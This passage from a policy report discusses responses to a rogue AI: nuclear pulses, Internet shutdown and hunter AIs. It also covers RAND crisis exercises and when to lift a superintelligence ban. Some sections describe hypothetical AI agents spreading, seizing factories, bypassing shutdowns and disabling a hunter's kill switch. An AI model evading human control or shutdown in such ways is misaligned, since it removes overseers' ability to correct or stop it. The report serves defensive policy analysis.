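which could ruin small components. Longer wires pick up more. Above a certain size, a bigger bomb makes little difference to the peak.

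Buildings give a lot of protection. Metal siding with no windows in it weakens the field tenfold, which would leave only 50 volts on the same antenna. Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. The attack could therefore wreck home computers and the power grid but leave many of the AI's chips working.

One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but only about 100,000 of them would get more than 75% of the peak strength. By Vermeer's estimate, covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

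15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Covering all of it would take 1,500 nuclear warheads, nearly as many as the United States has deployed. The explosions would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and Vermeer doesn't know how long recovery would take.

For the attack to make sense, four things would have to be true:

1. The pulse does enough damage to the equipment the AI needs.
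2. The United States has enough suitable warheads and missiles.
3. The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers don't respond with a massive attack of their own.

If each of the four assumptions had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. For the fourth, 80% is probably far too high, because Russia and China would see what looked exactly like a nuclear first strike. Nobody can test the first without setting off a nuclear bomb. An American test in 1962, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, put out about 300 street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, but that is weak evidence of what a pulse would do to a modern data centre. If the authorities know where the AI is, they would do better to cut the power there. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not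 be viable.

**Shutting down the Internet** could stop the AI from spreading and keep its copies from working together, but it would not destroy the AI. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the Internet.

One way to shut down the Internet is to disrupt routing. The Internet consists of many separate networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest carriers all withdrew this information at once, most of the Internet would become unreachable. But many of these carriers are outside the United States, and their automatic systems might undo the change. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

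Another way is to disable the system that turns names such as "example.com" into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them American and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Because so few organisations are involved, this would be the easiest of the three ways to arrange. However, other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day. An AI could also get around the shutdown by storing the numerical addresses, which are too long for people to remember.

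The last option is to disconnect the cables. More than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, and they carry over 99% of traffic between continents. Networks also connect at more than 1,000 exchange points. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But satellites, private cables and connections within countries would remain, and a complete disconnection would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. The Internet's designers gave it many alternative routes so that it would keep working when parts of it failed, and the AI could use those routes.

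Governments have shut down the Internet in their own countries. Egypt shut it down for five days during the 2011 uprising, and the OECD estimated direct losses of at least $90 million, or $18 million a day. The Taliban cut off Afghanistan for about two days in autumn 2025, which grounded flights and closed banks. Iran imposed a near-total shutdown for about three weeks from 8 January 2026, during mass protests. An Iranian minister reportedly put the losses at around $36 million a day, which would total more than $700 million.

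The Internet shutdowns in Egypt and Iran are each estimated to have cost about 3% of GDP for the days affected. The same share of world GDP would be about $10 billion a day. A worldwide shutdown would probably cost much more, because richer countries depend more on the Internet and nobody could rely on working networks abroad. But even $100 billion a day would be worth spending to prevent human extinction. A better objection is that the shutdown probably wouldn't work, because no government controls every connection on Earth. Egypt and Iran could give orders to the few companies that connected them to the outside world, and some Iranians still got online through smuggled satellite terminals.

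After a worldwide shutdown, people would also have to find and delete every copy of the AI without using the Internet themselves.

**Sending another AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of AI that could fight a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Either would do much less damage than nuclear explosions or a worldwide Internet shutdown. The hunter/killer could also have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from many scattered machines.

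People could lose control of an AI built to hunt down the rogue one. The hunter would have to be able to break into almost any computer and adapt to a clever opponent, the same abilities that make the rogue AI dangerous. It may lose if its makers restrict it, but otherwise they have to keep aDangerous AI under control, as the makers of a permanent gatekeeper would, with far less time for testing. A built-in kill switch might help, but the rogue AI could find it and use it to shut the hunter down.

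Computer worms provide a small precedent. In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, from the computers it infected and installed the security update they lacked. It also created so much traffic that it disrupted the US Navy's internal network and Air Canada's check-in system. Welchia was a simple program with a harmless purpose, and Blaster didn't resist removal.

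Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls them highly speculative. He suggests using the AI tools first, then shutting down the Internet, with nuclear explosions as the last resort. The tools come first because a hunter can't easily reach its targets once the Internet is down, and a pulse could destroy the machines it runs on. He doubts that even all three measures together would be enough, and concludes that it is imperative to prevent such a crisis.

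### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises

RAND has also studied how officials might behave in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president.

In the first half, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

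The participants struggled most with the question of who was behind the attack. If it was China, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They couldn't do both, but some measures made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and better protecting military communications.

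The groups also didn't know what to shut down. All four wanted to turn off infected machines, but thought the government had little ability to do so and would need help from the manufacturers, some of which were foreign. Lacking a better list, they used the government's general list of critical industries to decide what to protect. In one run, participants pointed out that they might not be able to trust their phones. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether to encourage people to destroy dangerous robots, since some of the machines might be needed to end the crisis.

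All four groups wanted to set up a way to talk to China about rogue AI in advance. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 could meet part of this need, if it works. In every run, at least some participants also wanted to keep developing AI for cyberdefence. A real crisis might therefore create pressure to relax a ban just when it was most needed.

An exercise like this is good at showing what information decision-makers would need but lack. It can't show how likely the crisis is, because the designers chose the story, or whether any response would work, because nobody tried one. Four runs are also very few. Even if only 47% of such groups would ask for a channel to China, all four would do so 5% of the time (0.47⁴). The groups were also not a random sample of people who would be in charge. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials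 and 33 were analysts, and the third group had only one official among its 12 members.

RAND plans to repeat the exercise with better-prepared responses and with tools the participants lacked, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. Governments could also test some of these responses for real by ordering a data centre to disconnect its network and shut down, and timing how long it takes.

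## How long to hold a ban, what delay costs and when to end it

If a ban on superintelligence works, governments will eventually have to decide whether to lift it. Developers will resume with the same unsolved problems if the ban ends too early, but if it lasts too long, people will die of diseases that better AI might have cured.

### A few years, a few decades or forever

A pause of a few years makes sense if safety researchers are close to succeeding, or would succeed quickly once they had the right system to study. It may not need a law, since a company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months. The United States and China could gain more time by jointly suspending large training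 runs for a fixed period, while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle.

Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they want an agreement that can last for decades and that leaders can end early if the work goes well. They expect governments would want at least several years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power, even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

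A permanent ban is for people who think superintelligence can never be safe, or that nobody should build it even if it could be. Few prominent supporters of a ban go that far. The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with help from genetically engineered geniuses. A permanent ban would also have to survive every later change of government and opinion.

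### Conditions for lifting the ban

Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest four conditions:

- alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI;
- a globally monitored project is ready to develop AI with due caution.

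The first condition is hard to meet. To be 95% confident that a method fails less than once in a thousand uses, researchers need about 3,000 successes in a row. They would have to test the method on the models the treaty permits, but Scher and colleagues themselves expect much tougher problems to appear only in more capable systems, where people could not recover from a failure. A perfect record on weak models would therefore be only moderate evidence that the method would work on a superintelligence.

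Safety tests have a similar weakness. In one of Bostrom's models, the chance that a system fails a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with a 10% risk would pass five in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk 33% of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish these two. They still improve decisions in the model, because developers launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't. This is a good argument for using evidence to decide when to end a ban, instead of setting a fixed date.

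Under MIRI's draft treaty, the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously to lift the ban. Admitting more countries to the council would make the treaty fairer, but it would also make the ban harder to lift. If each member had an independent 80% chance of accepting that the conditions had been met, a council of two would agree 64% of the time and a council of ten only 11%.

The opposite rule, under which the ban expires unless every member renews it, is too fragile. If the ban came up for renewal every three years, and the United States and China each had a 95% chance of agreeing each time, it would have only a 36% chance of surviving ten renewals. A sensible compromise is to keep the ban in force by default but let a large majority of a broader council raise the limits in small steps.

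The experts who advised the council would also have their own interests. Under a long ban, many would earn their living from safety research or inspections, while others would hope to return to building AI. Häggström also wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population, which would at least stop a few officials from deciding alone. But a vote on whether people accept the risk can't establish how large it is.

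### Can safety research advance without stronger models?

Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system capable of AGI. They could examine it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their research. Progress on safety would be very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, and would then slow as the easier problems ran out. He therefore suggests moving quickly to AGI and pausing before full deployment.

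Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains such a system. They doubt that its makers could use it to solve the alignment problem, because early AGIs may not be capable enough, and more capable ones are more dangerous. The makers would also need an AI that was already aligned, or a way to get honest work out of one that wasn't.

How long a ban should last depends heavily on this disagreement. If the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth every year, it falls to 30% after five years and 2% after thirty. But if researchers can't get it below 20% without stronger models, they reach that level in about nine years, and the rest of a thirty-year ban doesn't lower the risk further. Today's models still lie and fall for users' tricks, so researchers have plenty to work on for now. If progress on those problems stalled, a closely monitored project could train slightly stronger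 models, which would be safer than lifting the ban everywhere.

### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so a year's delay might result in most of those 62 million deaths. Fewer deaths would be preventable at first, because doctors would have to test new treatments and get them to billions of people. But even if only a tenth were preventable, a ten-year delay would result in 62 million avoidable deaths.

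A ban wouldn't stop all medical progress. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that scientists could get most of the benefits by using AI tools that remain under human control. He concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer, but says almost everyone would still enjoy them eventually. That is true only if the delay is short, because about 7% of the people now alive will have died after ten years, and about half after fifty.

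The economic loss depends on how much the forbidden AI would have contributed. If it would have raised annual growth in a $120 trillion world economy by one percentage point, a ten-year ban would cost about $68 trillion in lost output, more than half of one year's world GDP.

A long halt also leaves people exposed to other dangers that a well-aligned superintelligence might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Existing AI, which would remain in use during the ban, may make some of these dangers worse. The added risk from a halt is hard to estimate because a new AI could create dangers as easily as it removed them.

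### When waiting stops paying

A simple comparison shows what the decision depends on. Launching a superintelligence now has a probability *p* of killing everyone, and otherwise gives people very long lives. Each year of waiting lowers *p* by *d*, but a share *m* of the people now alive die during that year. A person's chance of benefiting is 1 − *p* if the launch happens now and (1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) if it happens next year. Waiting is better for people now alive as long as

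*m* < *d* / (1 − *p* + *d*).

The table gives the yearly death rate at which waiting stops paying.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 0.1 points a year | 0.5 points a year | 1 point a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.55% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 0.12% | 0.62% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 0.20% | 0.99% | 2.0% |

The world's actual death rate is about 0.75% a year. Waiting is worthwhile in all three rows if research lowers the risk by one percentage point a year, and in none of them if it lowers the risk by a tenth of a point. At a risk of 20%, waiting is worthwhile if research lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 points a year.

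The answer also depends on a person's age. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, and would benefit from waiting if waiting cut a 20% risk by 0.06 points. An 85-year-old with a 9% chance of dying would need a cut of about 8 points to benefit. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off would usually shorten the wait.

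### Bostrom's calculation and the replies

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching increases life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom told a critic that the model doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable, since it leaves out many important considerations.

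His next model lets people wait while the risk falls by a constant percentage each year. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *r* measures how fast the risk falls. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match the 40 years people have left. If the risk falls by a tenth each year (*r* = 0.105), the formula recommends launching at a risk of 18.6%.

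But 2.5% is more than three times the present death rate. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so the model greatly overstates how many would die during a short wait. With a rate of 0.75%, the formula implies launching only once the risk has fallen to 6%.

| Risk if launched today | Best wait in Bostrom's model | Best wait at today's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years |
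| 50% | 9 years | 20 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 25 years |

The longest waits in the last column are somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, changing a single assumption lengthens the pause from months to about a decade. Other assumptions matter too. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years, but if life after the launch is also twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. He advises readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers.

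Several readers objected to what the model leaves out. One asked why it doesn't estimate the chance that biotechnology developed without superintelligence will extend life. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said it has been slow so far. Others pointed out that the new treatments might reach only the rich, or that whoever controlled the AI might force everyone else into servitude, which could be worse than death. The last two objections are strong because the case for an early launch depends on nearly everyone getting a long, good life.

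Another reader argued that the model's result would always be to wait, because anyone who ran it again a year later would get the same answer. This is wrong as long as safety research makes progress, because the actual risk then falls every year toward the model's fixed threshold for launching.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom's calculation deliberately considers only people now alive. If future generations together count *F* times as much as they do, the death rate at which waiting stops paying becomes

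(1 + *F*) × *d* / (1 − *p* + *d*).

Giving future generations the same total weight as the present one (*F* = 1) doubles it. With *F* = 100, a 20% risk and today's death rate, waiting needs to cut the risk by only 0.006 percentage points a year to be worthwhile, instead of 0.6. Future generations lose little from a delay of a few decades, but extinction would prevent them from existing.

Even someone who cared only about future generations shouldn't wait forever, because something else could wipe out humanity in the meantime. If those other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove them, waiting makes sense only while each year of delay cuts a 20% AI risk by more than about 0.08 percentage points. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two kinds of risk and concludes that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could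 be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who valued mainly their own survival should accept more. The officials who decided when to end a ban would therefore have a personal reason to end it too early, especially if they were old.

How much people care about future generations is disputed. One defender of Bostrom's approach cited falling birth rates and a study in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Häggström, who does care about future generations, expects the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

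Moderate concern for the future is enough to change the result. One reader reran Bostrom's model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years, even with the high death rate. Together with the correction for the death rate, this makes a halt of a decade or more reasonable for anyone who puts the risk at 20% and expects steady progress on safety, but it doesn't justify waiting decades if progress stops.

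### How a long ban could decay

The hardware needed for a dangerous training run would shrink over time, even if the research ban slowed this. Sudden jumps in efficiency are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress. Another such discovery could come with little warning, and an entirely different approach to AI might need far less hardware. The clearest sign of trouble would be new models trained within the limits scoring higher and higher on the same tests.

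Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would run such tests but keep the detailed results secret unless its director thought releasing them would reduce the risk of extinction. Secrecy makes sense for a result that shows how to build something dangerous, but it would also make it hard for outsiders to see that the ban was failing, or that officials were keeping it longer than necessary. The body could at least publish a yearly score for the best permitted models.

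Secret stockpiles could grow through many small thefts as well as one large project. Inspectors should worry if the number of chips reported as broken rises without a technical reason, if suppliers sell more high-bandwidth memory than the declared factories use, or if several experts in the same field stop publishing and can't explain where they work.

Political support may fade because the ban is working. Voters who have never seen an AI disaster may start to ask why they are paying to prevent one. If the chance that an essential country leaves is 3% a year, the treaty has only a 40% chance of lasting thirty years. For a 90% chance, the yearly risk has to be about 0.35%. A country leaving MIRI's treaty would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure that it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. That could work with a small country, but the United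 States or China could refuse to cooperate. Well before any formal withdrawal, governments would probably leave inspectors' posts unfilled, postpone review conferences and exempt military projects.

Some people would want to prolong the ban whether or not it was still needed. Inspectors would have careers to protect, and companies licensed to sell existing AI wouldn't have to compete with better systems. Bostrom adds that decision-makers who are neither very old nor very sick might always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group of the same age would make the same choice. A ban has probably outlived its purpose if officials tighten the conditions for lifting it each time researchers meet them, or can't name any result that would persuade them. Governments could guard against this by writing down at the start what evidence would end the ban, and having scientists who don't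 work for the treaty body review that evidence.

### Is a late failure worse than no ban?

Bostrom warns that AI could advance explosively after a pause if chips and algorithms had kept improving during it. If methods improved only 1.5-fold a year during a ten-year ban, a training run after the ban would achieve as much as one with about 58 times the computation before it. Developers could make that jump within months, leaving people no chance to get used to the systems in between. A secret project might also make the jump first, run by people who had broken the law and had little contact with outside safety researchers.

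On the other hand, a ban that failed after ten years would still have given people ten more years of life and safety researchers ten more years to work. Whether it was a mistake depends on how much more dangerous the late race was than the early one would have been. Suppose that racing now carries a 30% risk of extinction, a careful launch after a successful ban carries 5%, and the ban has an even chance of lasting until then. The overall risk with the ban is lower as long as

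0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × (risk after a failed ban) < 30%,

which means that a failed ban would have to raise the risk above 55% to make matters worse. If the ban had only a one-in-five chance of success, the limit would be about 36%. This ignores the people who die of other causes while waiting. A weak ban could therefore easily do more harm than good, particularly if it stopped the careful developers and left research on chips and algorithms alone.

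Governments should plan for a ban's failure before it happens. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of giving up the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. That choice would be less desperate if the monitored joint project already had staff, a data centre and safety rules, and if the treaty stated how many missing chips, or how high a test score, would allow the project to start.
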